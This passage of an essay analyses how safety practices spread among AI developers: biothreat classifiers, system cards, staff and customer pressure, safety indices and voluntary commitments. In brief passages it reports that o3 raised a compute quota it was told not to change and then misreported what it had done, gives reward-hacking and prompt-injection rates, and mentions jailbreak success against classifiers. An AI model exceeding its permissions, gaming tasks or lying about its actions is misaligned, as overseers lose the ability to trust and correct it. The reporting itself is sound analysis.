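OpenAI runs a comparable filter. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports that a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" for biological and chemical threats was already running on o3 and o4-mini, whose system card OpenAI (2025) published on 16 April. In July, OpenAI put a two-stage filter on ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks such as booking travel. ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI classified as having "high" biological capability, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same classification and activated the associated safeguards.

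In the ChatGPT agent system, a fast classifier checks whether a message relates to biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides whether the content is dangerous. OpenAI reports that the first stage caught 96% of biology content in tests. On deliberately difficult examples, the second stage caught about 84% of the dangerous content, and roughly a third of what it flagged wasn't dangerous. OpenAI says it accepted some wrongly blocked requests to catch more dangerous ones. Anthropic tested its filters on different questions, so the two companies' filters can't be compared using these numbers.

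The timing makes copying unlikely. OpenAI was running its monitor on a product about ten weeks after Anthropic announced the classifiers, and in that announcement Anthropic described using them in its own products as a future plan. OpenAI also said in July 2025 that its safeguards built on more than a year of work on biological and chemical risk, so that work began well before Anthropic's paper.

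OpenAI also had its own reason to act. In the o3 system card, it wrote that several tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It expected its models to cross that threshold soon and was spending more on safeguards. Anthropic, which had similar models, was preparing for a similar threshold in its own policy, and the two companies ended up with similar filters.

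If either company borrowed the two-stage design, it was more likely Anthropic, since OpenAI described its version about six months earlier. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's version as related work but note that its first stage looks for a topic, while theirs looks for attempts to get around the safeguards. Engineers have long put a check that takes little compute in front of one that takes more, though, so Anthropic may not have needed to borrow the idea.

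It is harder to tell which other developers have a filter like this. A company whose safety framework covers biological weapons could try to meet its commitment with refusal training alone. The Anthropic experiments suggest this would be a weak defence. On a sample of the prompts human attackers wrote for the prototype, refusal training lowered the attack success rate from about 16% to 14%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

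### Practices that spread further

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has spread much further than any weapons filter. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced this method in 2017, partly as safety research, and almost all chatbot makers now use it or a close variant. It has a clear commercial benefit because customers pay for models that follow instructions, and a raw language model just continues whatever text it receives.

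System cards have also spread widely among the large developers. They grew out of model cards, short standard reports that a group of mostly Google researchers proposed in 2018. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all now publish some version with their major models. A card helps sales a little, because it shows off test scores and reassures business customers, and it takes little extra work because the company has already run most of the tests. Some of the contents are bad for sales. The card for o3 describes a test in which the model was told not to change a computing quota, raised it from 100 to 500 credits anyway and then gave a false account of what it had done. But each company decides what goes into its cards, so a rival can adopt the format and leave out findings like that.

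Fewer companies have published specifications of model behaviour. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in 2023 (separate from the classifiers' rules), and OpenAI followed with its Model Spec in 2024. These documents set out how a model should act when, for example, a user's wishes conflict with someone else's safety. They help businesses that build on a model predict what it will do, and critics can quote them when the model doesn't follow them. In July 2025 Karnofsky was still hoping that most AI companies would publish one at some point.

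### Does only profitable safety spread?

These three practices spread roughly in order of how much money they make. Karnofsky acknowledges that some people see human feedback as a commercial innovation and think its success shows it was never really about safety. If they are right, its spread is weak evidence about whether rivals will adopt a measure that only costs them money.

Training with human feedback may even have made the race worse. In OpenAI's tests in 2022, people preferred the answers of a small model with this training to those of a model more than a hundred times its size without it. The technique, which has roots in safety research, made language models much more useful and helped turn them into a product that attracted investors and competitors. Someone would probably have found another way to make chatbots useful, but nobody knows how much later. Karnofsky mentioned the debate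 about whether such techniques make AI safer but chose not to go into it.

Weapons filters are a better test of the objection, because ordinary customers gain nothing from them and occasionally have an answer blocked. OpenAI built one before Anthropic had published a cheap design. So practices that don't help sales can spread, at least between two companies that already say they worry about the risk.

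OpenAI did benefit from its filter, though, because the filter helped it release a product that its own rules would otherwise have held back. Its policy required strong safeguards for any model with high biological capability. According to ailabwatch, in *ChatGPT Agent*, ChatGPT agent was the first system that OpenAI argued was safe because of its safeguards. A developer without such a rule doesn't get this benefit. And if a filter allows a company to release more capable models sooner, it matters a lot whether the filter works.

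OpenAI's decision also fits poorly with Karnofsky's plan, because low compute overhead can't explain it. Better evidence for the plan would be a developer that had no filter before January 2026 and installed one after Anthropic showed how to run it with about 1% more compute.

Karnofsky answers the worry about cost by comparing safety measures to solar power. Clean energy once looked far too expensive next to coal, but subsidised research brought the price down until solar could compete on its own merits. He thinks safety measures can follow the same path, and gives human feedback as an example for anyone who considers it a good thing. He doesn't claim that every measure will.

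People bought solar panels once they were cheap enough because the electricity saved them money. A weapons filter will never save its owner money, even if it costs almost nothing, so a developer that doesn't care about bioweapons and expects no penalty will refuse to pay even $10 million for one. Someone has to pressure such a developer, and the research makes that easier because a customer or legislature that could never make a company spend $237 million might be able to make it spend $10 million.

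The analogy also doesn't help with measures whose drawback is the delay they cause. If a company holds a model back for three months to test it, better engineering might shorten the tests, but a rival can still sell a newer model during whatever delay remains.

Someone also has to pay for the research, much as governments subsidised solar power for years. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic can afford it because the chance to do this work attracts talented people, which gives the company some slack that its rivals don't have. Wiblin suggested that competition might soon force Anthropic to spend nearly everything on keeping up, and Karnofsky called that "a very strong possibility".

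He hopes that cheap measures will eventually make models less likely to scheme against their developers. One of his suggestions is to search the training process for cases that accidentally rewarded a model for cheating, lying or seeking power, and remove them. This might not cost much, but a rival that can't see the benefit has little reason to spend even a little on it. Anthropic could persuade a sceptical rival that its classifiers work by counting the jailbreaks they stop. It is much harder to measure how far a change in training has reduced a model's tendency to scheme, especially when models can recognise a test.

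## Pressure from staff, customers and the public

Staff, customers or the public can press a company to adopt a safeguard that earns it nothing. Karnofsky's race to the top works only if careful companies gain from being careful and the rivals that lose out respond by becoming more careful themselves. Those rivals could instead offer higher salaries.

### Does safety attract staff?

Karnofsky argues that safety work partly makes up for the resources it uses by attracting talented people. He told 80,000 Hours that many of Anthropic's best people are there "exactly because they want to pay the safety tax". He also thinks some very good managers wouldn't want to run a company they felt bad about, though he said this partly in praise of his wife.

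Anthropic attracts researchers and engineers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 of these people for each one it lost, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, more than to any other company.

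Fast growth inflates these ratios. Suppose two labs each start the year with 100 staff and lose 10 of them. If one grows by 152%, Anthropic's annual rate in Zeki's data, it has to hire 162 people, or about 16 for each departure. If the other grows by 27%, DeepMind's rate, it has to hire 37, or about 4 for each departure. The first lab's ratio is about four times the second's, even though their staff are equally loyal.

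Retention is a better measure of loyalty. The venture capital firm SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) put two-year retention at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. Anthropic was clearly ahead of OpenAI but barely ahead of DeepMind. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the Anthropic figure covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was very new. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse.

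The sources also disagree about the size of Anthropic's advantage. Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports that in August 2025 SignalFire counted 2.68 engineers joining Anthropic for each one who left. Zeki's figure for 2025 is eight times higher. The two firms count different groups of people, but both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third, so the ranking is more believable than the numbers.

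### Safety, pay or prestige

The best evidence that the mission matters to staff comes from the summer of 2025, when Meta offered some researchers enormous pay packages. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match them and said that some of his employees turned Meta down and "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". The newspaper Mint could name only two employees who had left for Meta.

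But staying at Anthropic also turned out to be lucrative. Investors valued the company at $170 billion at the time, and the November 2026 share sale valued it at $1.3 trillion, nearly eight times as much. An engineer who foresaw some of that growth would have stayed even with no interest in safety.

The people leaving DeepMind don't seem to be leaving over safety. Three current and two former employees told Nolan about cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, shares in companies yet to go public, low morale and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. Some researchers also disliked being told to build products, and DeepMind had made it harder to publish papers. Meta hired 21% of those who left, almost as many as Anthropic did, and few people would join Meta because of its record on AI safety.

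Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mint that mission and culture matter more when pay doesn't differ hugely. He also thinks the attraction is partly "cyclic", because people want to work on whichever model is the hottest. Safety probably decides some close choices between employers, which helps Anthropic somewhat, but its effect is hard to separate from the appeal of a successful company.

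Pressure from staff may matter less as Anthropic grows. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, lists Google, Meta, Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and Databricks as Anthropic's main sources of recruits. OpenAI, whose unhappy safety researchers founded Anthropic, isn't on the list. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) finds that the sales, marketing and design departments of frontier labs now look much like those of big technology companies.

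Amodei has reportedly worried that large financial incentives will make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the mission. According to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Candidates can probably tell which answer the company wants, and with salaries of up to $850,000 a year, they have a reason to give it. Whether employees stay once they are free to sell their shares will be a better test of their motives.

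There is even less evidence for the second half of the race to the top, in which rivals respond by becoming more careful. Meta responded to its shortage of talent with money, and Google organised DeepMind more tightly around its Gemini products, neither of which makes AI safer.

### What customers reward

Amodei argues that safety attracts customers. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports him saying that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that the world needs such models to avoid disaster.

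He is probably right about some faults. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker, launched by the safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, of how models behave when they carry out tasks on their own. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's best models 4.1%, but xAI's Grok 4.7 did it 50.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Another test measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open-weight model from Nvidia.

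A business loses money if its AI agent fakes work or obeys a stranger's email, so it has good reason to buy from the companies at the top of these lists. Fixing these faults might also reduce larger risks, because a model that cheats on a programming task might also cheat on a safety test.

The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken when someone keeps attacking them. A bank that uses an agent to process invoices loses nothing from this weakness, so it has no reason to pay extra for a model that resists such attacks.

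Some customers pay for uses that a careful company would forbid. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If that share applies to its $33 billion in revenue from the first nine months of the year, those customers paid between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Many of them may be rival labs training their own models on Claude's answers, which isn't necessarily dangerous, but a company that strictly enforces its terms gives up that revenue.

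Members of the public have sometimes rewarded companies for taking a principled stand. Downloads of Anthropic's app rose after the company refused the Pentagon's demands in February 2026. But that dispute was in the news for weeks. Customers are unlikely to hear about a company that spends an extra month testing for bioweapons risk, let alone switch to its products.

Despite any goodwill from February, Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which was slow by its own standards. thezvi attributes this mainly to customers' disappointment with several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Revenue doesn't show how many of February's new users stayed, but it suggests that customers spend most of their money on the better model.

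### Grading companies in public

Customers and recruits need to be able to compare companies before they can reward safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to help them compare, and to embarrass the companies that do badly. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes grades twice a year. Seven outside experts review evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and grade each company in each area. The experts decide how much each indicator counts. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones secret, so outsiders can't tell how far the experts disagreed.

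In July 2026, it graded nine companies in six areas. One area, existential safety, covers how well the companies are preparing for AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
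| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, Meta got a higher grade, three got the same grade and four got a lower one. Those four may not have become more careless, because the experts may have marked more strictly as models became more dangerous. Still, the results are no evidence that public grading is working.

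Meta is the only company that may have changed because of its grade. It rose from sixth place to fourth, and the Future of Life Institute praised its more detailed safety framework. However, the institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Those deadlines explain Meta's new framework at least as well as the Index does. In the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause development, and the experts criticised them for it.

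The companies with the worst grades seem to care least about their grades. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and they have the four lowest scores. Not answering may have lowered their scores somewhat, since the Index grades companies partly on sharing information. Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, said the framework didn't suit its way of developing AI.

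### The cage-free model

Activists can also target one company at a time and ask it for something specific. Karnofsky saw this work for farm animals when he led Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. At the time, many animal advocates were trying to persuade people to become vegan or hoping for a legal ban on factory farming. Open Philanthropy hired Lewis Bollard, who favoured pressuring corporations. Advocates asked grocers and fast-food chains to promise to use only cage-free eggs. Ten protesters could be enough to get a company to agree, and once some companies had agreed, others quickly followed.

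Karnofsky estimated in July 2025 that companies had kept "like 50%, maybe more" of these pledges. Advocates protested again when a company broke its pledge. He considers this Open Philanthropy's most successful programme by overall impact. His estimate is rough, and he helped pay for the campaign, but even half would be a good result because every farm that gives up cages helps its own hens.

He says the pledges worked only because they were cheap for the companies and made a real difference to the animals. He expects AI companies to resist protests more than food companies did, and thinks more of the work will be deciding what to ask for. Once a cheap measure exists, journalists could report which companies use it, and employees at the others might start to complain.

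Wiblin was sceptical because of xAI. In July 2025, an update caused its Grok model to call itself Hitler and make antisemitic remarks. The press covered this widely, yet xAI carried on and, as far as he knew, was still hiring. Karnofsky replied that some food companies also ignore animal welfare, and that partial adoption would still be much safer than none.

The public is worried enough to support such campaigns. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. It also ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voter backlash in the November 2026 election. So far, this worry seems to affect how people vote more than which chatbot they choose.

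### When one defector can undo the gain

The comparison with eggs has a serious weakness, because one AI company that drops a safeguard for a few months may undo the benefit of other companies' safeguards. When a grocer keeps its cage-free pledge for a year and then breaks it, the hens have still had a better year, and other grocers' hens are unaffected.

With weakest-link practices, one company's brief lapse can do lasting harm. Suppose ten companies block questions about making pathogens and one of them switches off its filter for three months. A would-be attacker can get the instructions in that time and keep them after the filter returns. If a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, it can't take them back. A joint slowdown has a similar problem, because a company that secretly keeps training for a few months could gain a lead that pushes the others back into the race.

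A 50% success rate also helps much less here. In the earlier example of ten developers facing a thief, protecting five lowers the thief's chance of stealing at least one model only from 99.9% to 97.6%.

The objection fails for additive practices. If a company stops checking its models for backdoors for three months, it endangers its own customers, but customers of the other nine companies can still rely on their models. If it stops publishing research on how its models behave, the world temporarily loses only that company's findings. Activists who want to copy the cage-free campaign should therefore start with additive practices, because companies that only half keep their promises still achieve about half the good.

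### Where the race to the top falls short

Companies sometimes match each other's practices. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI has since announced that it will allow at least some form of this, according to Zvi in *AI #197*. Competition also gives developers a strong reason to fix any fault that annoys their customers.

Pressure from staff, customers and the public can be slow, and it doesn't reach every developer. It can make most of them somewhat safer without changing the least careful. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, and Meta published one 17 months later. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish theirs. All four companies offer open-weight models, and customers can choose them because they are cheap or because they can be altered, whatever safety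 grades the companies get.

A race to the top doesn't guarantee that the winner is safe enough either, because a company only has to look better than its rivals. Anthropic has the highest score in the Index, but the same experts gave it a D+ for existential safety. Even if its overall score fell from 2.66 to 2.29, a recruit who wanted to work for the most careful company would still choose it over OpenAI.

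## Voluntary commitments and how well companies keep them

A recruit who wants more than a relative ranking can look up each company's written commitments and check whether it has kept them. Companies have made many such commitments since 2023.

### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, including Nvidia and Cohere, and Apple signed in July 2024. They agreed to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to label AI-generated sound and images, report what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

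The White House commitments ran to three pages and didn't specify how much a company had to do to meet them. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best. Signatories meant to keep the promises until laws covered the same issues. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action".

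That November, at the British government's summit at Bletchley Park, four developers agreed to give access to their systems for testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a more demanding text. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and describe the safeguards that would keep risks below them. If no safeguards could do that, the company had to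 promise not to develop or deploy the model. Companies could change their approach but had to explain their reasons publicly.

### Who has published a framework

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, proposed frameworks of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one. Four more companies later joined the Seoul commitments, bringing the total to 20. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

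METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight. IBM summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published one for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, France's Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and three Chinese companies (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, now called Z.ai) had published nothing.

So no Chinese company had kept the Seoul promise. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed it, and Moonshot, which makes the leading open-weight model, isn't on METR's list. It can be hard to tell whether a company has even published a framework. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded Z.ai's framework as published and partly implemented, but METR found no such document, and the institute's own July 2026 report lists Z.ai as having none.

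Chinese developers make safety promises at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw enough agreement between Chinese and Western companies' promises to suggest an informal route to international rules. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a detailed risk framework with the consultancy Concordia AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Chinese companies must also follow binding national rules, so even those without a safety framework face some constraints. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought that deferring entirely to the government amounted to "complete passivity" about the most extreme risks.

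### What the frameworks share

Most frameworks consist of if-then rules. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the company must strengthen its safeguards before going further. METR counted how many of the 12 frameworks contain each of nine common elements.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | none |
| Some form of oversight | 12 | none |
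| A process for updating the policy | 12 | none |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| When and how often to test | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

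All 12 companies described safeguards and explained how they might change their policies, but fewer said when they would stop development. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had agreed in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't contain, yet by METR's count none of them included conditions for halting development in its framework.

Even where the companies agree, their wording leaves room for interpretation. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold at a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is a model that can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. The two thresholds describe much the same danger, but a company that wanted to release a borderline model could dispute what counts as "significantly" or "meaningful".

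### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording of each directly from the text. For example, it split the promise to protect model weights into three indicators: whether the company stores weights securely, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

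A company got a point only if its own published material showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports and stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, and they agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague.

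The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies scored lowest on their commitment to model-weight security, with an average of 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results section. The averages differ because the paper gives Palantir zero in one place and full marks in the other, but the commitment ranks last either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, and most companies earned none.

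Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. Several got full marks because they make no such products, and the eight that do averaged 84%. The only other indicators that nearly every company satisfied took little effort or were good for business. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, and all 16 had joined a government-run consortium for sharing safety information. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the US government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority.

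These scores don't show that the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September 2023, though both groups had over 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect what companies would have done without the commitments.

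The scoring was also generous, because Wang and colleagues gave points for meeting a minimum standard even when a company's other actions worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation there.

### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, set a much harder test. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in managing AI risks, and they compared the 12 frameworks with what companies in aviation, nuclear power and finance have to do. They used 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions that count equally:

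- Risk identification: does the company look for dangers, including new ones, and work out how they could lead to harm?
- Risk analysis and evaluation: does it state how much risk it will accept, and set measurable thresholds to match?
- Risk treatment: does it specify its safeguards in advance and check that they work?
- Risk governance: does it say who decides, who can object and who audits the result?

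Frameworks received between 0% (no mention) and 100% (exemplary) on each criterion, and commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The table shows these scores beside those from the White House study.

| Company | Framework (SaferAI) | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|
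| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| G42 | 24% | did not sign |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% (Google) |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% |
| xAI | 16% | did not sign |
| Magic | 11% | did not sign |
| Naver | 10% | did not sign |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

A company can score 80% in one column and 34% in the other because Wang and colleagues asked whether the company had done something that fits a loose promise, while Stelling and colleagues asked whether its policy would satisfy a nuclear regulator. The rankings are more informative than the scores, and they roughly agree. Anthropic and OpenAI rank highest in both columns, and Nvidia and Cohere score lowest among the eight companies that appear in both.

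Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. To see what was already feasible, they combined the best scores any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all these practices would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was largest in governance, where it would score 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the 12 frameworks did not cover internal audit, and only Anthropic's described in any detail an executive responsible for risk.

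One reason for caution is that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they scored G42 too generously. They scored the version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

The most important finding is that most companies use vague phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their biggest decisions, including whether to pause development, and often don't make clear who has the final say. They describe the risk they won't accept with words like "severe", without giving a way to measure it. A company that says it may consider a pause if risks become unacceptable can carry on and claim that it considered a pause, or that the risks were acceptable. Nobody outside the company can then show that it broke its word.

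### Disclosure and conduct

Both studies score companies on published documents. Wang and colleagues warn that a company may score zero on a commitment only because it didn't publish what it did. This is especially likely for the lowest-scoring commitment, protection against theft, because describing defences publicly could help thieves.

The error can also go the other way. Stelling and colleagues take every framework at face value, so a company that writes strict rules and ignores them scores better than one that does the safety work without publishing commitments to it. This partly explains why Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind in their ranking, although two other assessments that look beyond the frameworks put Google DeepMind well ahead. Meta's document has more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases that let the company decide later.

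So a high score means that a company has told outsiders what to hold it to, but someone still has to check whether it did those things.

### Three disputed promises

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power.

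OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. That summer he said OpenAI would devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. The original 20% was meant for the Superalignment team's research on a future danger, while "safety efforts" could include filters and routine testing that OpenAI needs to sell its products. The four years allowed for the original pledge don't end until July 2027. That pledge has also become easier to meet. If OpenAI has ten times the computing power it had in July 2023, for example, the promised amount is 2% of the present total.

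Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised, both to the White House and at the Seoul summit, to report on its models' capabilities and limitations. Google said the release was experimental and that the documentation would come later. It published a short card about three weeks later and a longer report at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers.

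Google published the card after a short delay of three weeks, but people were already using the model, so the card came too late to inform anyone's objection to the release. If a company can put off its safety report by calling a public product experimental, it can do so with any product. Wang and colleagues had given Google 86% for public reporting, based on evidence that ended three months earlier.

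xAI signed the Seoul commitments and published a draft framework in time for the French summit in February 2025. The draft applied only to future models that xAI hadn't begun to develop, and the company promised a revised version within three months. That deadline passed on 10 May without a new framework or a public explanation. The final version is dated 20 August, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), more than three months late.

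In July, between the missed deadline and the final version of its safety framework, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, which it didn't publish until August. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded the capability thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that the final framework no longer contained those thresholds. METR reads the final framework differently and still counts it among those with capability thresholds. Little information is available on xAI's side of the story. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed xAI's framework as substantially implemented, the same status it gave Anthropic based on Anthropic's own survey answer.

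### Why companies keep some promises

Whether companies keep a commitment depends largely on how much they must give up. A framework takes some staff a few months to write, and 12 of 20 signatories wrote one, which is about the rate Karnofsky estimated for cage-free egg pledges. Committing a fifth of a company's computing power is a far larger sacrifice, because the chips its alignment team uses can't also train the next model or serve customers.

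OpenAI's pledge also looked more precise than it was. It contained a number, but outsiders didn't know how much computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 or how much the team used. The Seoul promise to publish a framework by a certain summit was much easier to check, since anyone could look on the company's website. The rest of the Seoul text is harder to verify, and several companies met the promise to publish with a vague document.

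Deadlines seem to help even when companies miss them. xAI produced its draft in time for the summit, and when it missed a second deadline it had set itself, critics could say exactly how late it was. Google's promises to report on its models had no deadline, so it could argue that the model card wasn't due yet.

Someone with access to the evidence also has to check whether companies keep their commitments. METR can keep a public list of frameworks because the documents are public. The dispute over OpenAI's computing power became public only because people who knew the team's work talked. Outsiders usually have neither public documents nor insider accounts of how a company protects its model weights, so they have to rely on what the company chooses to say. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a promise, on what they did to fulfil it.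 They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments alongside its actions, though Anthropic writes the page itself.

Three disputes and two scorecards are too little evidence to show which of these factors matters most, especially since the most demanding promises are often the hardest to observe. The three disputes also became known because something went wrong. A company that keeps a demanding promise gets little attention, so the industry's overall record may be somewhat better than these disputes suggest.

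The record may also be worse than it appears, because a company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, although the Seoul commitments require companies to explain such changes publicly. Four companies have already weakened their pause pledges. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do. If companies base their safeguards on those of their rivals, one careless developer can give all the others a justification for relaxing theirs.

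## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from pause pledge to revision

Anthropic weakened its pause pledge before it had to pause. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which the company published in September 2023 and rewrote in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, many other companies had modelled their own frameworks on the RSP. Those companies therefore had reason to watch what Anthropic did next.

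Most of what outsiders know about how the policy worked inside the company comes from Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. He was defending his own work, and his family has a large stake in Anthropic. But he also helped invent this kind of policy, so some of the mistakes he describes are his own.

### How the original policy worked

The 2023 policy paired each capability threshold with the safeguards Anthropic would need by the time a model reached it, and grouped them into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model was about to cross a threshold and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause development and release until they were.

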